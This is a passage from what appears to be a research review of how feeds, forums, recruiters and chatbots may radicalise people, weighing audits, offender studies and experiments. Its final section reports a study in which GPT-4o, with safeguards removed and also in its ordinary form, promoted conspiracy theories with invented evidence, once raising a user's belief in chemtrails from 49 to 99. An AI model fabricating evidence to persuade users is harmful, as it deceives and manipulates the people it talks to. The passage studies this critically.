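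On 1 May, two days before the attack, an American posing convincingly as an Islamic State supporter in the same network called on "brothers in Texas" to go to the contest with weapons. Police later arrested him. There is no evidence that his message changed Simpson's mind. But his success as an impostor suggests that online supporters didn't always need a real connection to the group to be accepted. This slightly weakens the argument that a bot would fail because it has no genuine record as a fighter.

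Press reports attached more importance to Junaid Hussain, a British hacker who had joined the Islamic State in or after 2013. Unnamed officials described him as an important recruiter and instigator of attacks. Researchers use the term "virtual entrepreneurs" for people in this role, who belong to a group and use the internet to find and guide attackers in countries they cannot easily reach. Hussain communicated with Simpson, possibly in private as well, but so did many others, including Tariq Hamayun, a British fighter in Raqqa, the Syrian city that was then the group's main base. In Berger's view, most supporters issued general calls to attack, and specific guidance was the exception.

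A virtual entrepreneur is the closest human parallel to a chatbot that helps someone become an attacker. The entrepreneur and the recruit never meet, they communicate mostly by text, and the recruit may have no comrades nearby, so physical presence is not essential. But the recruit could still believe that a real person in Syria was risking his life for the cause and would know whether the attack took place. Simpson also had many supporters around him, so his case can't show whether one remote contact would have been enough.

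We also don't know how often the approach failed. Berger estimated that at least 40,000 Twitter accounts actively supported the Islamic State in 2015, perhaps 2,000 of them writing mainly in English. He thought most people who posted in its support would never act. He quotes a supporter who pressed a conservative Muslim to show loyalty to fellow believers and appears to have been ignored. Berger's *Step-by-Step Online CVE* attributes part of the group's success to volume, because social media let it sift through more potential recruits than ever before. That explanation would be consistent with a low success rate.

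### Convicted extremists who radicalised online and offline

One large comparison of online and offline radicalisation draws on assessments by the prison service in England and Wales, which assesses people convicted of extremist offences on 22 factors covering their engagement with a cause, their intent to offend for it and their capability to do so. In *The Internet and radicalisation pathways*, Kenyon, Binder and Baker-Beall (2022) examined assessments of 490 offenders written between October 2010 and December 2021. They focused on 437 people who had held extremist views before prison and whose route they could identify, and sorted them by whether they had radicalised mainly online, mainly offline, or through both. Psychologists or probation officers wrote the assessments, and they interviewed 81 per cent of the offenders in the full sample.

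The internet had some influence on 8 per cent of those sentenced before 2007 and 92 per cent of those sentenced between 2019 and 2021. Much of this increase follows the spread of the internet. Radicalisation through a mix of online and offline contact was the most common route among people sentenced from 2013 to 2018, but radicalisation mainly online overtook it among those sentenced from 2019 to 2021. Kenyon and colleagues present this as evidence against Paul Gill and colleagues, who argued in 2015 that online versus offline radicalisation is a "false dichotomy" because plotters are regularly active in both settings.

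The disagreement seems smaller than that. The earlier years fit Gill's view well, and people classed as radicalised "mainly online" may still have had some offline contact. The last period also contains only 64 people. Courts sentenced about a third of them after the first pandemic lockdown began in March 2020, although many must have radicalised earlier.

Of the people who radicalised mainly online, 84 per cent had committed a non-violent offence and 57 per cent had offended entirely online. Their most common offences were spreading terrorist material, stirring up racial hatred or encouraging terrorism. Assessors recorded a strong presence of mental health problems, neurodivergence (such as autism) or personality difficulties in 42 per cent of them, a higher share than for either of the other routes. They were also more likely to have been through an unsettled period, such as a move, a bereavement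 or a change of job.

The researchers classed 85 per cent of this group as lone offenders, but that label describes their offline contacts. Talking with like-minded people online was one of the behaviours that best distinguished them from people who radicalised offline, along with learning from online sources and using open social media. The "online" category therefore combines posts in a feed, members of a forum and recruiters who write to one person. These are at least three of the influences we need to separate, and we can't tell from this category which of them mattered. It also doesn't show that people often radicalise alone online with nobody replying to them, which would be the closest precedent for a chatbot that influences people only through the content it produces.

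The three routes differed most in what people went on to do.

| | Mainly online | Online and offline | Mainly offline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers' plots that went beyond planning | 29% | 39% | 66% |
| Attackers' plots that succeeded | 18% | 22% | 58% |
| Rated engagement with the cause | Lowest | Highest | In between |
| Rated intent | Lowest | Highest | In between |
| Rated capability | Lowest | In between | Highest |
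| Later convicted of another terrorism offence | 3% | 10% | 2% |

The 137 "attackers" either carried out an attack or were convicted of preparing one. Police or security services stopped all the failed plots by people who had radicalised mainly online. These attackers were also more likely than the offline group to announce their intentions on the internet, which may have made them easier to catch.

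The percentages imply that there were only about 17 online attackers, of whom three succeeded. At the mixed group's success rate, about four would have succeeded, so the data show no meaningful difference between those two groups. Both differ much more from the offline group, but some of that gap may reflect the kind of attack. About 28 per cent of the offline group's plots involved unarmed assault, vandalism or criminal damage, which are easier to carry out than a bombing. Offline cases also tend to be older, and the police may have become better at stopping plots since.

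Two other studies that Kenyon and colleagues cite do find a similar pattern. Hamid and Ariza (2022) studied 439 jihadist-inspired attackers in eight Western countries and found that those who radicalised mostly offline were more likely to complete an attack. Whittaker (2021) found that, among 231 Islamic State terrorists in the United States, those who used the internet were less successful in achieving their goals. The result is plausible because personal contacts can supply skills, equipment and encouragement. It also gives some reason to expect that a person who radicalises with a chatbot and no human contacts would be less capable than a member of a cell, unless the chatbot can make up for the missing skills.

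Part of the contrast could also come from how the courts select offenders. Sharing or possessing terrorist material is a crime that often leaves a digital record. Someone who posts manuals online enters the sample because of that activity, and an assessor will probably conclude that they radicalised online. The police may never notice someone who praises an attack among friends in a pub. This would make the online group look less violent even if the two routes were equally dangerous. The sample also leaves out attackers who died in the act and people who escaped arrest, so it misses some of the most serious cases.

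Later convictions are hard to interpret because people had been free for different lengths of time, and some were still in prison. The difference between the mixed and offline groups is statistically significant, but the people who radicalised online had mostly been sentenced more recently, so they had less opportunity to reoffend. The ratings are based on more people than the figures for plots. Kenyon and colleagues' first analysis included only 29 people who had radicalised mainly online. The update included 108, and they were still the lowest-rated group. The update also includes the offenders from the first analysis, so it is only partly a replication. *Understanding the Role of the Internet in the Process of Radicalisation* (2024), which covers 235 people, is the journal version of the first analysis and should not count as separate evidence.

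Offenders' own explanations may also be unreliable. Offenders may want to impress an assessor, protect a friend or blame a website, and even honest ones may not know what changed their minds. Wolfowicz and colleagues report that dozens of imprisoned terrorism offenders told interviewers that the media had little effect on their own beliefs but a strong effect on other people. Psychologists call this the third-person effect, and find it in the general public too. Someone who had gradually adopted views from a chatbot might similarly say that it had little effect on them.

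### Peers, media and violence in the pooled studies

Most biographies lack a comparison group, but the two reviews introduced earlier pool studies that include both people who had radicalised and people who had not. The 2021 review, by Wolfowicz and colleagues, drew on 1,302 results to examine risk factors in democratic countries. Radicalisation was most strongly linked to psychological factors and to factors that also predict ordinary crime, such as low self-control and delinquent friends, and most weakly to age, education and other social characteristics. The 2022 review applied the same approach to the media.

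Both report correlations, which run from 0 for no relationship to 1 for a perfect one. The type of medium mattered very little. Wolfowicz and colleagues found correlations with radical beliefs of 0.01 for watching television, 0.02 for using Facebook and 0.05 for time spent online. The correlation for taking part in discussion forums was 0.17, but that figure comes from only two studies with 429 people in total. The correlation for feeling attached to an online network was 0.20, but it fell to 0.07 when the reviewers left out a single study.

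The links were stronger when researchers asked specifically about radical content. Passive exposure means coming across such material. Active exposure means looking for it or engaging with it, which would include asking a chatbot to explain or defend an attacker's manifesto. For radical beliefs, the correlations were 0.24 for passive exposure and 0.22 for active exposure. For radical violence, they were 0.23 and 0.28. The correlation with beliefs was therefore about the same for both kinds of exposure, and the slightly higher figure for active exposure and violence is within the margin of error.

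In the earlier review, having deviant peers had a correlation of 0.30 with radical violence, the same as holding radical beliefs, while low self-control had a correlation of 0.28. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one thing that goes along with the other, which is 9 per cent for peers and about 8 per cent for active exposure. The margin of error for active exposure, from 0.21 to 0.36, easily includes the figure for peers, so there is no clear sign here that friends matter more than online content. Personal ties mattered far more than social media in the German study, which seems to conflict with this, but that study is about how particular fighters came to leave home, while these correlations describe patterns across many people. Someone with extremist friends is also likely to see what those friends post.

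The correlation between passive exposure and violence also varied with whom researchers counted as violent. It was 0.13 when they compared terrorists with other people, and 0.32 when they asked members of the public to report their own political violence. The difference falls just short of conventional statistical significance, but it suggests that much of the headline figure may come from less serious acts. Two of the four results were also based on general social media use rather than exposure to radical content.

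Most risk factors are linked more strongly to a belief than to the corresponding behaviour. Exposure to radical content is an exception, and Wolfowicz and colleagues suggest that it may mainly affect people who are already radical, by confirming their beliefs and making them more likely to act. This would fit the worry about a chatbot that agrees with someone who is close to violence, but it remains a hypothesis. Testing this properly would mean following people with similar extremist beliefs to see whether those who then consumed more radical content were more likely to attack. The reviewers found too few studies that compared violent and non-violent extremists.

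Selection effects can arise with friends as well as with media. A young man may get to know a militant group's supporters because he already admires the group, and a later survey would record him as a radical with radical friends. Low self-control could also lead a person to delinquent friends, violent videos and violence, even if neither the friends nor the videos made him more violent.

Studies that follow people over time can separate some of these possibilities, but the media review found only two. In one of them, Gvirsman and colleagues (2016) adjusted for people's initial beliefs and the media violence they had already seen, and found no relationship between exposure and later radical attitudes. One study can't settle the matter, but we would expect this result if selection accounted for much of the correlation between radical content and radical belief.

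## What people do on feeds and forums: audits and posting records

People who seek out extremist content should reach it through subscriptions, searches and links, while those led there by a feed should arrive through recommendations they hadn't asked for. Researchers have looked for both patterns in viewing records and with automated accounts, and they have studied forums through members' posts. None of these studies assigned people to a channel at random. They can show what an algorithm offers and what people do, but seldom whether either changed anyone's beliefs.

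### The "rabbit hole" claim

*Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics* (2026) credits a 2018 article by the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci with the idea that YouTube recommends more and more extreme videos because they keep people watching. The idea gained ground in 2019, when the journalist Kevin Roose described one man's drift through YouTube into the alt-right, a loose and largely online part of the white supremacist movement. It combines two claims, that viewers move towards extreme content and that the algorithm causes this.

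The first part had early support. In *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube*, Horta Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues (2019) analysed more than 72 million comments on 349 channels. They compared alt-right channels with two milder groups: the "Intellectual Dark Web" of academics and podcasters who discuss controversial subjects such as race and IQ, and the "alt-lite", who flirt with white supremacist ideas but deny holding them. They then followed people who in 2017 had commented only on the milder channels. By 2018, about 12 per cent of those they could track had commented on an alt-right video, compared with about 5 per cent of people who had started on large media channels. Roughly 40 per cent of the people commenting on alt-right videos in 2018 had once commented only on the milder channels.

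The evidence on YouTube's algorithm was much weaker. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues simulated a viewer who starts on an alt-lite channel and follows five recommendations at random. The viewer reached an alt-right channel about 1 time in 25 by following suggested channels, but about 1 time in 2,000 by following suggested videos. The simulation used recommendations for someone with no viewing history, so it would have missed any effect of personalisation. In the same year, Ledwich and Zaitsev found that the algorithm tended to favour mainstream media over fringe channels.

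The commenters could also have moved for other reasons. The hosts of these channels often appeared on each other's shows, so a viewer might have followed a guest from one channel to the next without the algorithm recommending it. And people who commented on alt-lite videos probably already differed from people who commented on a fashion magazine's channel before either group saw anything from the alt-right.

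### What viewers would have watched anyway

An audit that finds extreme recommendations doesn't tell us what the viewer would have watched without them. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, designed an experiment on the algorithm to answer this. It had four steps:

1. They took 125 viewing histories from a panel of American desktop users, recorded between October 2021 and December 2022. Of these, 32 came from people who watched centrist news and 93 from people whose news viewing was largely far-right.
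2. For each history, four bots with separate accounts watched the same 60 videos in the same order, so that YouTube had the same information about all four.
3. One bot then watched the next 60 videos that the real person had watched. The other three followed only recommendations: one took the top video in the sidebar, one took a random video from the sidebar, and one took a random video from the homepage.
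4. The researchers scored each video by the political leaning of its channel, and compared the average for the bot that copied the person with the average for each of the others.

The quantity of interest is

preference = (average score of the person's own videos) − (average score of the recommended videos)

where a higher score means a video further to the right. If the person's next 60 videos averaged 0.10 and the recommended ones averaged 0.04 (invented figures), the person chose more partisan videos than YouTube would have supplied. In the experiment this difference was positive for all three ways of following recommendations. It was small for centrist viewers and largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right channels. It also stayed about the same as the bots watched more videos, whereas a rabbit hole should have taken the bots that followed recommendations steadily further out. A separate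 test with far-left viewers gave similar results.

A second experiment measured how long YouTube's recommendations continue to reflect an old interest. Bots watched 30 videos from a far-right viewer's history and then switched to a moderate viewer's history. Far-right videos almost disappeared from the sidebar after about 30 moderate videos. The homepage also became moderate on average at about that point, but a few far-right videos still appeared there after 90. When the bots first watched 120 videos from the far-right viewer's history, the sidebar adjusted just as quickly and the homepage more slowly.

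Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that recommendations, if anything, moderate what people watch. They limit this conclusion to the period after 2019, when YouTube changed its algorithm to recommend less "borderline" material. Nobody can rerun the experiment on the older version, so the early fears may have been right at the time. The study covers only desktop viewing, and its bots compressed several months of viewing into two or three days.

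The experiment's comparison has two further problems. The real person may have found some of those later videos by clicking on recommendations, so the "preference" may already include some of the algorithm's influence. The bots also choose at random. If 2 of the 20 videos in a sidebar are extreme, a bot will pick an extreme one about one time in ten, but a viewer who likes such videos can pick one every time. The experiment is therefore good evidence that YouTube was not pushing ordinary viewers towards the extremes, but weaker evidence that its recommendations made no difference to people who were already interested.

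In *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users*, Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2022) used a browser extension to log the videos that 1,181 Americans watched and the recommendations they saw in the second half of 2020. Only 6 per cent watched anything from an extremist channel, such as that of the former Ku Klux Klan leader David Duke. More of them, 15 per cent, watched something from an "alternative" channel, meaning one that presents discredited views as unfairly marginalised. About seven people, or 0.6 per cent of participants, accounted for 80 per cent of the time spent on extremist channels. That is too few people for us to read much into their particular habits.

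Most of this audience had chosen to watch extremist videos. About 85 per cent of views came from people who subscribed to at least one extremist channel, and nearly half followed a visit to a site outside YouTube. Nine per cent of views followed a visit to alternative social media such as Gab and 4chan, which few participants used. People who had expressed hostility towards women in a 2018 survey watched far more extremist videos. The researchers' model predicts about 5 seconds of viewing a week for someone with the lowest hostile sexism score and 51 minutes for someone with the highest. The survey came two years before the viewing records, so the videos watched in 2020 can't have caused that hostility, although earlier ones might have.

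Chen and colleagues also defined the rabbit hole as following a recommendation from a less extreme kind of channel to an alternative or extremist video, without subscribing to the new channel or any other of its kind. This happened to 3 per cent of participants and accounted for 0.01 per cent of video visits. For extremist channels alone, it happened to 1 per cent of participants.

These are small shares of a very large audience. If 1 per cent of American adults had the same experience, that would be about 2.5 million people in five months. Most of them would have watched one video and moved on, but a movement that needs only a few recruits could still benefit. Existing fans also got more recommendations for extremist videos than newcomers did. Of the recommendations shown beside extremist videos, 41 per cent were for other extremist videos. A feed can therefore help keep a person interested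 even if it rarely creates that interest.

### Why newer audits disagree

*Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) notes that YouTube's data service no longer supports many studies of this kind. Much of the newer work concerns other platforms, but *From institutional journalism to political extremes* (Figeac, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2026) uses older recordings of more than 12,000 automated sessions in YouTube's French news section, run before the 2022 presidential election. Each session began with no viewing history. Nearly all the recommended videos by politicians with a clear party affiliation came from figures of the far left and far right, such as Jean-Luc Mélenchon and Florian Philippot.

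Figeac and colleagues measured what YouTube shows a stranger but did not compare it with the supply of videos, so their result does not rule out a moderating effect. Their 1,000 most recommended sources included only five channels by moderate left-wing politicians and two by centrists. If moderates hardly used YouTube, even a neutral algorithm would have shown few of them. The far left and far right also dominated from the first step, and their dominance grew only slightly over the next four, so there was little sign of a rabbit hole. The exact totals are doubtful too, because the paper counts about 595,000 recommendations of far-left and far-right figures, but its counts for all YouTube-native creators, the category that includes them, add up to only about 300,000.

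On X, recommendations made the feed more hostile. Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, used a language model to run 1,120 accounts during the 24 days from the November 2024 US election. The accounts represented 14 invented Americans with different political views, and the model selected which posts to like and whom to follow. Each account used both the Following feed, which shows posts from followed accounts in chronological order, and the algorithmic For You feed.

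| Type of post | Share of Following feed | Share of For You feed | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 38.0% | 43.4% | +14% |
| Right-leaning | 14.9% | 18.4% | +23% |
| Left-leaning | 6.5% | 6.1% | −6% (not significant) |
| Sets groups against each other | 14.0% | 18.5% | +32% |
| Toxic | 3.9% | 5.4% | +39% |

Left-leaning accounts saw 80 per cent more toxic posts in the For You feed, while right-leaning accounts saw no significant change. Both groups saw similar increases in right-leaning posts. An algorithm that promotes posts that draw any strong reaction, including angry replies, might produce this pattern, but one that only showed people more of what they agreed with would not.

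Morosini and colleagues and Hosseinmardi and colleagues use different baselines, so both could be right. A recommended feed can contain angrier posts than a plain list of posts from accounts the user follows, and still be milder than what the most partisan users would pick for themselves. The For You feed also includes posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, so the audit measures the whole effect of switching feeds, not just the effect of ranking. Most toxic or partisan posts fall far short of extremist propaganda.

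The results for TikTok depend heavily on the topic. Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, ran 68 accounts in September 2025 and January 2026. In one part of the study, groups of eight accounts each searched for and liked videos on a single polarising topic, then spent up to an hour a day on TikTok's recommendations for 15 days. The climate change group was shown 6 videos on its topic in total, the vaccine group 126, the flat-earth group 735 and the US politics group 5,117. The researchers also programmed the accounts to like any cooking video that appeared, and cooking videos gradually took over the recommendations for every topic except politics. Someone without a competing interest such as cooking might have been shown a different mix of videos.

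Accounts that liked only one side of US politics went on seeing mostly that side, without drifting further. Accounts that liked both sides saw more left-leaning videos. *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (Ibrahim, Jang and Aldahoul, 2025) had found the opposite skew in 323 experiments, and traced it mainly to videos attacking the other party. The results may differ because attacks on whichever party holds the White House do well, though neither study tested this. A Democrat was president during the earlier audit and a Republican during the later one.

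The results of TikTok audits are also hard to reproduce and go out of date quickly, according to *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025). Small differences in how the accounts behave can greatly affect the results. In a pilot for *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026), accounts that watched partisan election videos but did nothing else did not receive a politically tailored feed. Taken together, the audits show that some feeds favour hostile or partisan material, and that this varies by platform, topic and year. They don't support a general rule that feeds make their users more extreme.

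These results don't carry over directly to chatbots, which have no stock of videos to choose from. But researchers could apply the counterfactual method by continuing a real conversation with several chatbots and checking whether the chatbots' replies were more or less extreme than the user's own next messages.

### Who keeps posting on extremist forums

If forums radicalise people by drawing them in, we might expect members' posts to become more frequent and more extreme over time. Some scholars have described far-right platforms as "hornets' nests" or "lone wolf incubators" on this basis. Ryan Scrivens and colleagues tested the idea on Stormfront with a sample of 99 right-wing extremists, some of whom had been violent offline. *Understanding the Online Posting Behaviours of Violent and Non-Violent Right-Wing Extremists* (Scrivens and Chermak, 2025) summarises the results.

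Posting generally fell over time, and about half of the users dropped out. The violent users posted less than the non-violent ones, and their posts contained less ideology and fewer calls to violence. The most prolific posters tended to be non-violent people who stayed for years and acted as the movement's ideologues. The people who argued hardest for violence were mostly not the ones who committed it, which fits the separation between opinion and action in McCauley and Moskalenko's two-pyramids model.

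However, people can stay involved without posting. In interviews, former violent extremists said they had changed how they behaved online to avoid the police and anti-fascist infiltrators. Others may have read the forum every day without posting, or moved to an encrypted app. Scrivens and colleagues count someone as having stopped after at least two years without a post, but they can't tell whether that person gave up extremism or pursued it elsewhere. They also don't know when each violent user committed violence, so they can't say whether posting rose or fell beforehand.

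Scrivens and Chermak advise analysts to worry less about frequent posters and more about quiet ones. This may be reasonable when choosing between two known extremists, but it's a poor way to search a whole forum. Suppose that 10 of a forum's 10,000 members are violent and 9 of those 10 seldom post. If 7,000 of the other members also seldom post, about 1 in 780 quiet members is violent. We can't estimate the real rate from the 99 users, because the researchers chose them to compare violent and non-violent people.

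Having an audience seems to have mattered to the violent users. Calls to violence made up a noticeably larger share of their posts on the forum's busiest days than on ordinary days, which was not true of the non-violent users. Some of the violent users who stopped posting also became more active just beforehand, and posted more calls to violence in particular. Scrivens and Chermak suggest that the busy days offered a chance to reach more people, and that the final posts may have been a last attempt to mobilise others.

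Scrivens and Chermak think some of the members who kept posting may also have belonged to groups offline and used the forum to recruit, which would have given them more reason to stay. If so, the forum extended relationships they already had offline, much as the internet did for many of the German foreign fighters. The data contain nothing on members' friends, jobs or mental health, so this remains a guess.

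### What happens when a community loses its platform

Bans are another way to study what holds a forum together. Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues (2020), in *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?*, followed two communities that Reddit shut out. Reddit banned r/Incels in November 2017, and in February 2020 it stopped most members of r/The_Donald, a pro-Trump forum with links to the alt-right, from posting. The leaders of both communities set up their own websites and urged members to follow. The researchers compared posts from the 120 days before and after each move, and fitted a trend line to each period to check for a sudden change.

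Both communities shrank. The_Donald's new site had about 14,400 fewer posts a day, a drop equal to 55 per cent of the earlier average, and about 4,800 fewer active users, a drop of 65 per cent. It also attracted fewer newcomers. The incel community lost about 2,650 posts a day, or 73 per cent of the earlier average, and its number of newcomers fell even more steeply.

Posts per person rose after the move because casual members left. The researchers looked for people who used the same name on both sites, and found 8,651 for The_Donald and 286 for the incels. These people had been unusually active on Reddit to begin with, and on average they posted less after the move, so the higher rate doesn't show that the ban made them more committed. The matched sample misses anyone who changed their name, including people who did so to be harder to trace.

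After The_Donald moved to its new site, the share of toxic posts about favourite targets such as Democrats and leftists rose by 0.9 percentage points, a 42 per cent increase. Members also used "we" and "they" in ways that suggested a stronger sense of group identity. Toxicity did not change significantly among the incels. The researchers measured toxicity with software that scores how rude or disrespectful a post is. These scores are only a rough guide to extremism and don't indicate violence. The researchers also had no similar community that stayed on Reddit for comparison, so they can't fully separate the effect of the move from that of the news in 2020.

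So a ban can leave a movement with fewer recruits and a more hostile core. This could make violence more or less likely, depending on how many of the people who left would have become dangerous and how much the move changed those who stayed, neither of which researchers can determine from posting records.

The bans give some indication of whether people use forums for the content or the company. Many members did not follow their forum to its new site, even though they could have read the material just as easily there, and those who did move posted less once there were fewer others to talk to. Hosseinmardi and colleagues cite a contrasting result for Parler, a right-wing social network that went offline in 2021. Its users made up for the lost conspiracy material by finding it elsewhere. We would expect both results if content is easy to replace but a particular group of people is not. The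 comparison is loose, because one study counted posts and the other counted what people read, and some Reddit users may not have heard about the new sites.

On balance, forums look more like company. Törnberg and Törnberg's description of Stormfront as a campfire fits this view, as does the violent users' habit of calling for violence when the forum was busiest. But a forum is a crowd, which gives members an audience and a reputation. A chatbot provides neither and gives one person undivided attention, so it is more like a single friend on a forum than the forum as a whole.

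### Where the group meets the groomer

The 764 network, which began on the chat platform Discord in 2021, combines one-to-one grooming with a group audience. The FBI has warned that members befriend children and other vulnerable people online, obtain intimate images or secrets, and use these to blackmail their victims into harming themselves on camera. Members share the recordings with one another and can gain standing by doing so, which gives them a reason to go further.

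The Islamic State's remote recruiters, by contrast, mostly relied on friendliness and a shared cause. A victim of 764 may keep obeying out of fear of exposure, without believing in anything. The usual distinction between content and company doesn't account for this coercion, and a safeguard that looked only for extremist claims wouldn't detect it.

Chatbots could contribute through the kind of handover from bot to human that Hall mentions. A member of such a network could use a bot to befriend many children, then take over once a child had shared something compromising. Patel's statement about chatbots in nihilistic communities would fit this.

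Scrivens and Chermak write that very little is known empirically about nihilistic violent extremism or the young people involved in it, and most studies of posting behaviour still rely on a single public forum, usually Stormfront. Grooming in private messages leaves few public posts to analyse. Because a groomer who moves a child from one app to another may look harmless to each company on its own, Scrivens and Chermak suggest building on Lantern, a programme technology companies already use to alert one another to accounts and material linked to child sexual exploitation.

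## Randomised experiments on feeds and on persuasive conversations

Researchers have tested whether feeds and chatbots change people's minds by randomly assigning people to different feeds or to chatbots told to persuade them. They can't randomly assign people to extremist recruiters, but one set of experiments compares chatbots with people paid to persuade strangers by text. Nearly all of these studies measure ordinary political opinions or belief in conspiracy theories rather than support for terrorism.

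### Switching X's algorithm on and off

In 2023, X let users choose between a chronological feed and an algorithmic one. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, used this choice to run an experiment without the company's help. They paid American users to stay on one of the two feeds, picked at random, for about seven weeks that summer, and 4,965 people completed the study. About three-quarters had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand. The study therefore contains two experiments, one that switched the algorithm on for people who had been using the chronological feed and one that switched it off for people who had been using the algorithmic feed.

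Switching the algorithm on moved people to the right by 0.12 SD on an index of questions about policy and current news. For example, 25 per cent of those who switched thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 20 per cent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching it off had no measurable effect on the index. Neither change affected party loyalty or affective polarisation, the gap between how people feel about their own party and the other one.

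The difference probably arose because the algorithm changed whom people followed. The algorithmic feed contained more posts from political activists than the chronological one (27 per cent against 22) and fewer from news organisations (11 per cent against 27). People who switched to the algorithm began following more accounts run by conservative activists. Posts from those accounts then appeared in their chronological feeds too, which came to contain 60 per cent more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. People who turn the algorithm off still follow the accounts it introduced, so they continue to see much of what it would have shown them.

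This complicates Chen and colleagues' finding that most views of extremist YouTube channels came from people who already subscribed to one. If recommendations also influence what people subscribe to, some of those subscriptions may have resulted from earlier recommendations.

The experiment that switched the algorithm on included only about 1,200 people, and the evidence on whom they followed comes from 556 of them. The participants had also chosen the chronological feed, and were older, better educated and more interested in news than other users. Gauthier and colleagues found the same asymmetry after adjusting for such differences, but they could not adjust for personality. The effect seems to come mainly from Republicans and independents. The study is evidence that a feed can change political opinions, but not that it radicalises people, because a more conservative view of inflation or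 the Trump investigations is not extremism.

### Other experiments on feeds

The earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram found no such effect. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta gave some users a chronological feed, removed reshared posts for a second group, and showed a third group less from politically like-minded sources. None of these changes affected polarisation or other political attitudes. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports the last experiment.

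Gauthier and colleagues think their mechanism helps explain the result for the chronological feed, because Meta's users kept following the same accounts. It would also fit a 2018 experiment in which people who left Facebook altogether became less polarised. It explains the experiment on like-minded sources less well, because that experiment pushed down posts from such sources, presumably including many that users already followed.

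Researchers have had more success when they targeted hostile posts directly. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a browser extension to rearrange the X feeds of 1,256 Americans for a week (*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*). A language model checked each political post for eight signs of hostility to democracy or to the other party, such as support for partisan violence, and posts with at least four counted as hostile. The extension moved these posts down for some participants and added more of them for others. Participants who saw fewer felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a scale of 0 to 100, and those who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder, each compared with a control group.

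Both estimates are imprecise, with confidence intervals that nearly reach zero. The extension moved down a median of 22 hostile posts a day in one group and added a median of 5 in the other, yet feelings changed by about the same amount. Adding a hostile post may have more effect than moving one down, but we would need a larger study to tell. Hostile posts also made people about 5 points angrier on a 100-point scale when the researchers asked them in the feed, but the difference had gone by the final survey.

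In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested five alternative rankings over six months with 9,386 people on Facebook, X and Reddit around the 2024 election. Most of the rankings were designed to reduce hostility between the parties. Together they lowered affective polarisation by 0.03 SD and narrowed the gap in feelings towards the two parties by about 1.5 degrees. The browser extension that re-ranked the feeds worked only on desktop computers, so participants could still see the ordinary feed on their phones. Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if a platform adopts such a ranking itself.

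Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested one-sided recommendations more directly in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*. They built a website that looked like YouTube and ran four experiments on it, with 8,883 people in total. In the first three, participants watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose what to watch next from four recommendations, for up to five videos. For some participants, two of the four recommendations took the same side as the video they had just seen, while for others, three did.

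The second group chose more one-sided videos, but their opinions hardly changed. The largest shift was 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, among moderates in one of the experiments, and most results were indistinguishable from zero. In the fourth experiment, participants watched a fixed sequence of videos that either stayed equally partisan or became steadily more extreme. Moderates moved slightly towards whichever side their videos supported, but the escalating sequence had no additional effect.

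These sessions lasted 23 minutes on average, and the researchers avoided subjects such as white nationalism for ethical reasons. Liu and colleagues say they cannot rule out effects from years of viewing or on a small group of susceptible people. Yu, Haroon and colleagues (2024) ran a month-long experiment, *Nudging recommendation algorithms increases news consumption and diversity on YouTube*, in which they changed the recommendations of 2,142 regular YouTube users to include more balanced news. People watched more news, but their attitudes and polarisation stayed the same. However, balanced news is not the material that worries people about YouTube, and a month is still short compared with years of viewing.

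### Talking people into a conspiracy theory

Unlike a feed, a chatbot can argue for a particular belief and answer the user's objections. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested how well this works in four studies with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their confidence that it was true, from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only people who answered between 25 and 75, and randomly assigned each one to a chatbot that argued for or against the theory. Participants typically sent four or five messages before rating the theory again.

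For the first study, the researchers removed nearly all safeguards from a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o and allowed it to invent evidence. The chatbot that promoted the theory raised belief by 13.6 points on average, and the one that argued against it lowered belief by 12.1. The difference in size is within the margin of error. In the second study, the ordinary version of GPT-4o complied with nearly every request to promote a theory and raised belief by 11.9 points, so its safeguards did little to prevent this.

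One participant in the second study was unsure whether the government used aircraft trails ("chemtrails") to control people's behaviour. GPT-4o endorsed the idea and supplied false evidence. By the end of the conversation, the participant said that people needed to stand up to those in power, and their confidence in the idea had risen from 49 to 99. It fell to 10 after a second conversation corrected the false claims. The researchers chose this case as an illustration, and most participants' beliefs changed much less. In the first study, belief rose by 40 points or more in only 7 per cent of those who talked to the promoting chatbot, and fell by at least that much in 16 per cent of those who talked to the opposing one.

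The corrections worked well across the studies. After the first study's promoting conversations, they lowered belief by 19.2 points, which left participants less convinced than they had been at the start. But the researchers had just told them that the chatbot had probably given them false information, and the correction came within minutes. In a closed loop, nobody would step in to warn or correct the user. Because of the corrections, the studies also could not measure how long the new beliefs would have lasted.

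In the first study, participants rated the promoting chatbot's arguments 4.1 out of 5, against 3.8 for the opposing chatbot's, and found the promoting chatbot more informative and collaborative. Their general trust in AI also rose slightly more after talking to it. Costello and colleagues suggest that this may be because participants had picked theories they found partly believable, so the promoting chatbot supported their judgement and the opposing one challenged it. The second study had similar results. In a pooled analysis of all four studies, however, the opposing chatbot received higher ratings, and Costello and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy. It is therefore safer to treat the promoting chatbot's higher ratings as a finding about GPT-4o than about persuasive chatbots in general.

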